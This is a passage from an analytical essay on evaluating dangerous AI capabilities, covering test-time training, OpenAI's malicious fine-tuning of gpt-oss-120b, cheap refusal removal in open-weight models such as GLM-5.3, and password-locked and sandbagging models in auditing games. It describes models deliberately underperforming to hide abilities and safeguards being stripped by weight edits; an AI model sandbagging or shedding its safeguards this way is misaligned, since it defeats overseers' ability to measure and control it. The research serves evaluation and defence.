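Liu and colleagues copied the training figures from the original publications instead of rerunning the training, so part of these small differences may be luck. Their frozen search without notes reached 0.380945 on the Erdős bound, which is worse than the 0.380906 that the original team got from plain independent sampling. The record has also moved, as a search log in *EvoDuet* (2026) includes a public code repository with a better bound of 0.380871. Still, nobody can now assume that changing the weights gives the highest score on mathematical constructions. Liu and colleagues did not test kernels, where training had shown its clearest advantage.

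A short update can even lower a model's success rate. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, a preprint from the company Arc Intelligence, Barnes (2026) gave a version of gpt-oss-120b between one and five gradient steps on GPU kernel tasks, in batches of five tasks. The chance that a single attempt produced a correct and faster kernel fell from 53% before the update to 31% after it (averaged over three runs). Without the update, the model almost always succeeded at least once in sixteen attempts. Barnes attributes the drop to a loss of variety, because the updates favoured mediocre kernels that worked early and made the unusual, better ones rarer.

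TTT-Discover's rewards were continuous and some of its problems were themselves GPU kernels, so its better results can't be due to sparser rewards, which is Barnes's explanation. More likely explanations are that it ran for 50 steps, let attempts build on earlier ones, and worked on problems that the frozen model was far from solving. An assessor who tries a brief update and sees no gain has therefore learned little about what a longer and better-designed run would do.

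### Training a small model to steer a frozen one

Customers of a closed model may be able to use per-task training even though they can't access the model's weights. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained only a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to propose changes to a solution in plain language. A much stronger model, GLM-5.2, turned each proposal into code while its weights stayed frozen.

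On a puzzle that involves packing irregular pieces into a board, GLM-5.2 guided by a small trained model scored 91.89 out of 100. The best human solution scored 89.10, and TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b scored 83.72. GLM-5.2 alone, searching without any weight updates, scored 83.80, but it ran under a different budget, so training the small model may not account for the whole difference. In a closer comparison, where gpt-oss-120b wrote the code in both cases, training only the small guide scored 83.19 and cost about 58% less than training gpt-oss-120b directly, which scored 83.72.

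GLM-5.2 only had to receive and return text, so in principle a customer of a closed model could do the same by training a small open model and sending its proposals to the closed model through an ordinary account. The closed model's weights would never change, so the result would count as a frozen-model score, but assessors who try only prompts and scaffolding would miss it. The customer would have to send thousands of related requests (3,840 attempts per run in the main experiments), which gives the developer a chance to notice.

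### Where the feedback comes from

Every per-task update needs a signal of what a good answer looks like. The signal can come from worked examples in the task, from agreement among the model's own answers, or from a verifier. The score after the update is relevant to safety only if a real user would have the same signal.

Some tasks, such as the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), come with worked examples. An ARC solver receives a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) hid one pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. They made more exercises by rotating the grids and swapping colours, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle. Accuracy on the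 public evaluation set rose from 18.3% to 47.1% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Some of that gain may come from having the model solve several transformed copies of each puzzle and vote on the answer.

The second experiment compares prompting and training more cleanly. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the model saw the same ten worked examples either only in the prompt or both in the prompt and in a brief training run. Accuracy was 50.5% with the prompt alone and 57.8% with training added. The benefit varied by task, and training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 80.4% on a task that involved evaluating logical expressions. An assessor can legitimately use this approach because anyone who has the task also has the examples.

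When there are no examples, the model's own answers can serve as a rough guide. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times. Reinforcement learning then treats the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. Because the method trains on the whole test set at once, practice on some questions can improve answers to others, and it isn't strictly a per-task update.

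Results were much weaker on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that resembles many written tests of hazardous knowledge. Across six models, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. Gains on mathematics were also smaller for harder problems. On one test, a small model gained 45 points in the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 17 in the hardest.

Zuo and colleagues explain why majority voting can work even when the vote is often wrong. On AIME, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers were scattered, so most of them didn't match the majority answer and correctly earned zero. The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because the model was right only about 13% of the time. A rule that gave every answer zero would have been correct about 87% of the time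 and taught the model nothing.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of voting into chance variation, which comes from sampling a limited number of answers, and bias, which occurs when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. More samples reduce the variation but not the bias, which in general nobody can detect without outside supervision. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), voting can also amplify noise when agreement is weak. For an assessor, this means voting is least trustworthy on questions where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which are the questions most likely to keep the model below a threshold. Even so, voting requires nothing that an attacker lacks.

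A verifier gives a much better signal when one exists. In the kernel contest, any programmer could time a kernel and check its correctness. For one of its programming contests, TTT-Discover trained on tests from the organisers' public generator and was scored on their private tests. For the gene data, it trained against one dataset and was scored on two others. In each case the feedback was available to an ordinary contestant, and the final score didn't depend on it alone.

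Zuo and colleagues deliberately trained a model on the answer key to a mathematics test, under the label "RL (leakage)", to find out how much training could improve its accuracy. Voting came close to the same accuracy, so the key added little on that test. It could add a great deal on a harder test, because the model would be learning the answers it is supposed to work out. If the verifier checks guesses against the key, three wrong guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question reveal the answer. This invalidates a best-of-N score as much as a score from an updated model.

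An assessor may therefore train on a signal only if a real user working on the same problem could get it too. In cybersecurity, an attacker can check whether an exploit works against their own copy of a program, so the assessor may train on that result. In the earlier example of the practice program, a verifier counted how many of four steps the model had completed. Counting the steps is fair if they are events that an attacker can observe, such as a crash or control over a region of memory. If the assessor wrote the list from the known solution, each reward contains a hint.

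Who counts as a real user depends on the threat model. A well-funded team could hire an expert to grade partial progress, so an assessor estimating what that team could do could provide similar grades during training. A novice working alone would have no such grader, so the same training run would overstate what the novice could do.

### Pass-or-fail tests and laboratory work

None of these experiments tested for dangerous capabilities, so their relevance to such tests is an inference. They are most relevant to the automation of AI research, which several developers' policies treat as a dangerous capability. That research includes writing fast GPU kernels, which can be scored objectively by timing them. A developer could reasonably include per-task updates when it tests a model on research engineering, although writing one fast kernel is far less than automating research.

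Software can check whether a cyberattack worked, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that TTT-Discover in its current form works only with continuous rewards. Many hacking exercises are scored only on whether the model recovered a hidden string, so until an attempt succeeds, there is no reward to train on. If a frozen model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a batch of 512 has about a 0.5% chance of containing a success, and the full 25,600 attempts have about a 23% chance.

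If one attempt does succeed, the assessor has a working exploit and can record that the model solved the task. Further training would make success more frequent, which matters if the test measures reliability, but the assessor would already know that the model can solve the task. So on a strict pass-or-fail task, there is no useful signal for a per-task update until the assessor has nearly established whether the model can solve it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the kernel results carry over to hacking.

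The doubt weakens when the task gives partial feedback. An exploit attempt may crash the program, leak some of its memory or reach two machines out of five, and an attacker can see all of these. Even then, the design of the reward matters. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares reward rules for test-time training on three tasks, with scores scaled by each task's baseline and the best human result. A reward of 1 for beating the baseline and 0 otherwise gave an average score of 0.210. A graded reward, whose top level went to attempts above a threshold that moved with the group's results, gave 1.033, and two intermediate designs gave about 0.29. The graded reward could be built because all three tasks had numerical scores. An assessor whose task returns only pass or fail would first have to find a way to measure partial progress.

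Laboratory biology poses a different problem because the feedback comes from physical experiments. If a laboratory could test 96 designs a week, the 25,600 attempts in one TTT-Discover run would take about five years. Few attackers would wait that long, and an assessor couldn't before a release. A per-task update in biology would therefore need a substitute for the experiment, such as a program that predicts whether a design will work. Training would then favour designs that the program scores highly, even where its predictions are wrong.

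The gene-data result shows the same weakness on a harmless problem. TTT-Discover improved the benchmark score, but Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, cautioned that better metrics may not lead to new biological insight. For written biology questions, the assessor can usually only use voting, which helped little on GPQA.

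## Fine-tuning on a hazardous domain before testing: the gpt-oss assessment

Domain fine-tuning avoids the problem of missing feedback on written biology questions, because the trainer already has answers to the training questions. OpenAI has published the fullest account of trying it on a model it was about to release. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company trained copies of the model to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking, then tested the copies. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

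The gpt-oss assessment was a response to a weakness in how earlier open releases were evaluated. Developers had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker can modify the model's weights.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data in a harmful field and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing power. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. (Someone who could would gain little from the release.)

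To act as the adversary, the team used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement-learning techniques and the training software the company uses for its own reasoning models. Very few outsiders could match that. In Redwood Research's terms, OpenAI was a strong bounding adversary in training skill, though its data and tools for this project were more modest.

The assumed attacker doesn't fit OpenAI's High threshold in biology well, because that threshold concerns novices, and a novice is unlikely to have a seven-figure budget and a reinforcement-learning team. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, which helps them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. That seems right for a novice working alone, though not for one who downloads a copy that a richer group has trained. OpenAI probably had no standard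 attacker profile to use. A year later, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still listed the systematic description of likely attackers as an underexplored part of misuse testing.

The team did not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for automating AI research. They judged the model far from High in that area, and they thought more training was unlikely to help much because the model had already practised many software engineering and research tasks. They did not test this judgement, and the later per-task training runs, in which the same model produced record-beating GPU kernels, are a reason to be a little wary of it.

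The team removed the model's refusals and trained it separately for biology and cybersecurity. Further training easily reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA held up.

### Why ended refusals are not new ability

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions on a test and gets a share *a* of the others right. If a refusal scores zero, then:

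score = (1 − *r*) · *a*

A model that refuses 90% of questions and gets half of the rest right scores 5%. If an assessor removes the refusals and changes nothing else, *r* falls to zero and the score rises to 50%. The model hasn't learned anything, since *a* was already 50%. Suppose the assessor then trains the model on biology and the score reaches 54%. Comparing only the released model with the final one would show a 49-point gain from fine-tuning, but 45 of those points would come from questions the model could already answer.

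The remedy is to test a refusal-only control, a copy of the model that has lost its refusals but has had no training in the field. The total gain then splits in two:

trained − released = (control − released) + (trained − control)

The first bracket measures how much capability the refusals hid, and the second measures how much domain training added. Only the second bears on premise 3. The first still matters for safety, but developers already account for it when they test helpful-only versions. The fair baseline for an updated model's score is therefore the frozen control's score, not the released model's.

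Wallace and colleagues made a refusal-free copy of gpt-oss-120b as a control and reported its results throughout. Separating the effect of domain training from the effect of removing refusals depends on how good this control is. If the training that removes refusals also makes the model worse at science, the control scores too low, and some of the improvement attributed to domain training is only a repair of that damage. This is why it matters that the GPQA scores held up. A control might also stop refusing but give vague answers, which a grader would mark as ignorance.

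Tools can confuse the comparison in a similar way. OpenAI's biology-trained model could search the web, and if its score rose because it could look things up, a frozen model with a browser might have improved too.

### Biology: a large rise with a small part from training

The biology training data fell into five categories: public sets of biology and chemistry questions, OpenAI's internal sets, general data for practising web research, data for removing refusals, and a synthetic set of laboratory protocols with planted errors. The team built the synthetic set because, in early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at debugging protocols.

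The team then ran four internal tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the expert baselines for most of them.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile PhD), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
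| ProtocolQA | The mistake in a published laboratory protocol | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | The mistake in an unpublished protocol that an expert has used | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline |

The Gryphon result shows why the control is needed. The released model scored about 0% because it refused, and the trained one beat the experts. According to the model card, all the refusal-free versions of gpt-oss-120b could put together information on every stage the test covers, so domain training wasn't needed for that. Without the control, fine-tuning would seem to have created the model's expertise.

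The other three tests are mostly harmless in wording, and the released model seldom refused them, so refusals can't explain much of any gain there. Wallace and colleagues at first attribute the improvement in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. Later, when they compare it with the cyber results, they say that most of it came from the end of refusals and the browsing tool. The two statements are compatible, but the second leaves little of the gain to attribute to the weight updates themselves. The team also trained the model to use its browser better, which may account for some of the browsing gain. Still, gpt-oss-120b had learned to browse before release, so an assessor who gave a browser to the frozen, refusal-free model would probably have found a good part of that gain.

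OpenAI then compared the trained model with o3, a closed reasoning model that it had judged to be below High. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too. The results in the two documents come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss-120b, and that change or chance could easily produce a one-point difference.

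The trained gpt-oss-120b usually scored higher than other open models, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within the noise of Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking on the Gryphon questions. It clearly beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so did the version without the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what people could already get, although it had not fine-tuned the rival models.

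SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, ran four more written tests with OpenAI, covering work with particular pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. After also considering longer design tasks and manual probing, SecureBio judged the model to be below o3 overall in reliability and depth.

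Having several copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer didn't raise the score either. This fits the weak results of majority voting in per-task training on GPQA.

### Cybersecurity: 264 challenges and almost no gain

For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises like the invented practice program with its hidden string. The team sorted public competition challenges by difficulty, trained on the 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised ones, and held out the professional ones for the final test.

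They kept a third set of tasks, the public hacking collection Cybench, for early stopping, which means ending training once the score on a separate set stops improving. If they had used the professional challenges for this, they would have picked the version that happened to do best on the final test, and the final score would have been too high. They also blocked websites with solutions to the challenges and saw no sign that the model cheated through its browser.

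A professional challenge counted as solved if any one of 12 attempts succeeded, so the original model's score already included some of the benefit of repeated sampling. The trained model scored only slightly higher, and the difference was within the confidence intervals, meaning random variation could plausibly account for it. Some intervals in the study are several points wide, so the data are as consistent with a true gain of a few points as with no gain. The model card puts the trained model three points below o3.

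The team also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where the model must chain several steps into a complete attack. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on all five. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts with hints succeeded, while the model card, also from OpenAI, reports that none did. The scores without hints are good evidence that none of these models could run such an attack alone, but they show little about the effect of fine-tuning, because a model could get much better at the individual steps and still not complete an attack on any of the networks.

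The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, software that had the model propose several next steps and choose among them, and more attempts per challenge. None of these helped much either. Each added at most four points, which would not have brought gpt-oss-120b up to o3's level.

An attacker can afford more attempts than an assessor, so the team estimated how far sheer repetition could go. They fitted this curve:

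pass@*k* = 100 · (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, as in the invented best-of-50 example. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. According to the fitted curve, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. The team call this estimate naive, and it extrapolates a long way, but their interpretation seems sensible. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines could make that many attempts, while a group trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's live network probably couldn't.

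### Why the cyber gain was small

Wallace and colleagues say the gain was small because the things that had helped in biology were missing. The original gpt-oss-120b never refused the cyber tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Browsing added almost nothing. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

The remaining failures were general ones. The model wasted time on long-running commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, or gave up on a promising approach and guessed. The team wasn't surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises did little to fix this, because the model had already had extensive training on long tasks with tools.

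If the explanation is right, the cyber result is good evidence about gpt-oss-120b but only weak evidence about its successors. Hacking practice didn't help a model whose main trouble was carrying out long tasks. A model that handles long tasks well but lacks particular security skills might gain much more, and the strongest open models of 2026 are better at long tasks than gpt-oss-120b was.

The team used training methods that few attackers have, but acknowledges that it may still have underestimated what a real attacker could achieve. Its training sets were small and patchy. The hacking set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). The team's scaffolding was also basic. Many attackers could improve on it, and other groups have had better results with software that divides a job among several copies of a model.

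They were also unsure how much adding knowledge would increase the model's hazardous abilities. Some of these abilities depend more on facts than on reasoning, and reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss-120b and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. An attacker might add the missing material back through further pre-training.

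OpenAI's o4-mini matches gpt-oss-120b on general benchmarks, but OpenAI hadn't cut its biology data in the same way. When OpenAI removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture, the two models did about equally well on biology. This is indirect evidence that an attacker wouldn't gain much by restoring the data, but also that cutting it had given little protection.

The question is still open for other kinds of model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied small open-weight models trained on proteins. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked and was selective, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The result may not transfer to chatbots, but it does mean that a developer who cites filtered data as a reason to publish weights should fine-tune the model before relying on that argument.

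The gpt-oss assessment gives modest support at best for premise 3. Domain training added some capability in biology, though probably not much once refusals and browsing are set aside, and no detectable amount in hacking. The model was below High before the training, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that it was still below High afterwards, so the training didn't change the decision. The check was still worth making, because OpenAI couldn't have known the result in advance and could never recall the model's weights once they were released.

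### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI showed its method to three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. METR published an account of its part in the review in October 2025.

OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, mattered for catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could get. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier run of the same method on o4-mini. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve what METR published.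 METR reports that OpenAI's review led to one material edit, the removal of a reference to the unpublished draft, and didn't change METR's conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine. In its own table, METR lists eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. Six of the 17 were highly urgent, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six.

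Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test on published protocols. The earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a model's score on protocol debugging could decide whether OpenAI classed it as High. After METR's comments, OpenAI added the synthetic protocols with planted errors to the training data. It also reran every model on a corrected version of the test, because the earlier version had overestimated performance. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it on the grounds that nothing else gave the same signal.

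METR also asked for refusal rates before and after the training, and for a statement of which failures came from refusal and which from inability. OpenAI's published graphs include the refusal-only control, which makes this distinction measurable.

METR still objected to the lack of clear criteria for classing a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR hopes that OpenAI will open them to outside scrutiny.

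Outsiders can see that the trained model fell short of o3 and of the experts on some tests. Without the thresholds, though, they don't know how far it was from High, so they can't tell whether a better-trained copy would have reached it.

In a footnote, METR points out another gap. Nobody asked it to consider an actor who has more resources than the assumed attacker and might unintentionally increase the model's hazardous abilities. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights, which other people then train further. Only the last person in that chain would need bad intentions, and they would need very little money.

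### Open-weight models released in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

No developer or outside group appears to have published a domain fine-tuning assessment of Meta's Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model card *Muse Glimmer 30B* does cover chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under the heading of preparedness. A rating of these risks is an upper bound on what downloaders could do with the model only if it accounts for further training.

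Two government agencies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. CAISI describes the results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the agencies could run. According to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot published the weights afterwards. Kimi K3 failed to reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks involving the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The most capable comparison models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so testing a version trained only to stop refusing would probably have added little. Training the model on hacking might have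 added more, and a score of zero with unchanged weights doesn't show how close the model was to succeeding.

Among the 2026 models, the test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, comes nearest to the gpt-oss assessment, though only for the refusal-removal part. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The 100% came from a copy whose weights they had edited to suppress refusals. They work at Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are risky.

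ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese trade-press report on the same work, puts the computing cost of the edit at about $4,400. Refusals on three standard sets of harmful requests fell to between 2% and 12%. Scores on science tests stayed about the same, and on some of the cyber tests the edited copy was only a few per cent worse. OpenAI likewise found that ending refusals in gpt-oss-120b left its ability roughly unchanged. The edit cost a tiny fraction of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI had assumed for its attacker. RAND researchers who tested several open-weight models reached a similar view on cost. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads that work, describes removing the safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack.

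GLM-5.3 is a far more capable hacker than gpt-oss-120b was. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits for Chrome's web-program engine in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built 56. On a harder internal benchmark, it took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% on the same measures. CAISI, which doesn't sell a product, separately found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

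The security company Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 without changing its weights. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI saw the same lack of refusals from gpt-oss-120b on hacking tests.

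Irregular also found a problem that affects any test built from public material. In a separate exercise on finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. OpenAI's professional hacking challenges were also public. Excluding them from the fine-tuning set was necessary, but gpt-oss-120b could still have been trained on them earlier.

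None of these tests of GLM-5.3 seems to have included training it to hack. Anthropic's edited copy is equivalent to OpenAI's refusal-only control, but there is no hacking-trained copy to show what domain training adds. This matters more than it would have for gpt-oss-120b, because GLM-5.3 can already complete some attacks, and hacking practice might make it succeed at them more often.

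## Revealing a hidden ability or teaching a new one

If somebody trained GLM-5.3 to hack and its score rose, you couldn't tell from the new score alone whether training had brought out skill the model already had but didn't use, or taught it skill it lacked. People often call both elicitation, but they differ in who could benefit from the gain and in how much further the score is likely to rise.

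### What it means for a model to have an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts to define when a model has a capability and when that capability is hidden. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who doesn't know the prompt that brings it out.

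On these definitions, a weight update reveals an ability if the frozen model already had it, and teaches the ability if it did not. An assessor can show that a model has an ability by finding one prompt that works, but showing that it lacks the ability is much harder, because nobody can try every prompt.

The training method alone doesn't show whether a model already had an ability or learned it in training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making a model's accessible behaviours more likely from expanding the set of behaviours it can reach, and argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour that it wouldn't have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may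 only amplify what it could already do.

Suppose a frozen model scores 12% and its fine-tuned copy scores 40%. If training revealed an ability the model already had, 12% understated the frozen model's ability. This matters even if the weights never leave the developer's servers, because a customer may find the prompt that the assessor missed. If training taught the ability, 12% was about right for customers of a closed model, and 40% applies only to people who can train it. Those people could also raise the score above 40% with more training.

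Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that actors with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, whereas teaching an absent one takes more information. Some abilities fall between the two definitions because no prompt brings them out but a handful of training examples does. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession excludes these abilities. They still matter for a release decision, because customers who can only send prompts can't use them, but anyone who has the weights can bring them out with little effort.

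### Hiding an ability on purpose

To test whether training recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model that is known to have one, so they hide one themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password, placed before and after the question, was an innocuous sentence telling the model to read the problem carefully. They then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password.

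The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. They were versions of DeepSeek for programming, mathematics and explaining faults in code, and Mistral-7B for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They imitated weaker models from the Pythia family, which had 1 billion parameters for most tasks and 7 billion for MMLU.

On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration, repeated many times in training, was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations wasn't much better than training on four. Restoring performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one group of mathematics problems also restored performance on the other groups, even when each group had its own password.

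The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but never matched their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from assessments like the one Anthropic did of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

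The team also tried reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the team trained it on each round's best 64. This recovered most of the hidden programming and critique ability. It did much worse on mathematics, because the model was imitating one so weak at the subject that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Per-task updates have the same problem on pass-or-fail hacking tasks.

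*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, also hid abilities behind passwords. Only fine-tuning recovered the hidden coding ability.

### The auditing game

In those studies, the people training the models knew there was something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the UK's AISI with collaborators at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming and on which tests. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew to be harmless.

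In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train the models. In the second, it had 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 demonstrations per test. The table shows how confident the blue team was at the end of each phase that a model was hiding something.

| Model | What the red team did | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
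|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made Llama-3.3-70B imitate Llama-3.1-8B on most tasks unless it saw a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made Llama-3.3-70B underperform only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Gave a harmless model odd habits, such as double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made a harmless model switch languages now and then | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded out the harmless Llama-3.1-8B to look larger | 95% | 95% |

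The numbers are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for a model that was hiding something and at most 50% for a harmless one. Even so, the blue team correctly classified only one model in the first phase and two in the second.

Cedar had not seemed to be underperforming on purpose, because its wrong answers resembled the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. In the second phase, the auditors trained every model except Yew repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a test question. They had no time to train Yew, so their confidence about it did not change. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in proportion to how much it had been holding back on each test.

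The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train on hacking tasks. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that a single hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain came from something other than the ability the red team had locked. The demonstration might have taught Oak a useful way of working, or exposed skill that the original Llama model also left unused, but the experiment doesn't show which. The auditors' procedure probably also added to the gain, since they kept whichever stage of training gave the largest rise on the test itself.

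Training also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding any ability. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA, which kept the auditors suspicious of it, and the harmless comparison model gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard. On a tic-tac-toe test, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated game. The demonstration clearly taught these models how to win rather than revealing a hidden ability.

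Taylor and colleagues concluded that hidden underperformance is easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend removing it by training on the tested task. False alarms are harmless if an assessor only wants to know how well the trained model can do, but they are a problem if the assessor wants to say that the score with frozen weights was wrong.

Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals to almost nothing, but Cedar and Oak did no better, and their scores on most tests dropped. Earlier studies had recovered locked abilities this way, often with training data much closer to the test questions. An assessor who uses a refusal-only control, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, therefore can't assume that it reveals all of the model's hidden abilities. Some of the gain that seems to come from domain training could still be ability the model already had.

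### Are planted abilities too easy to find?

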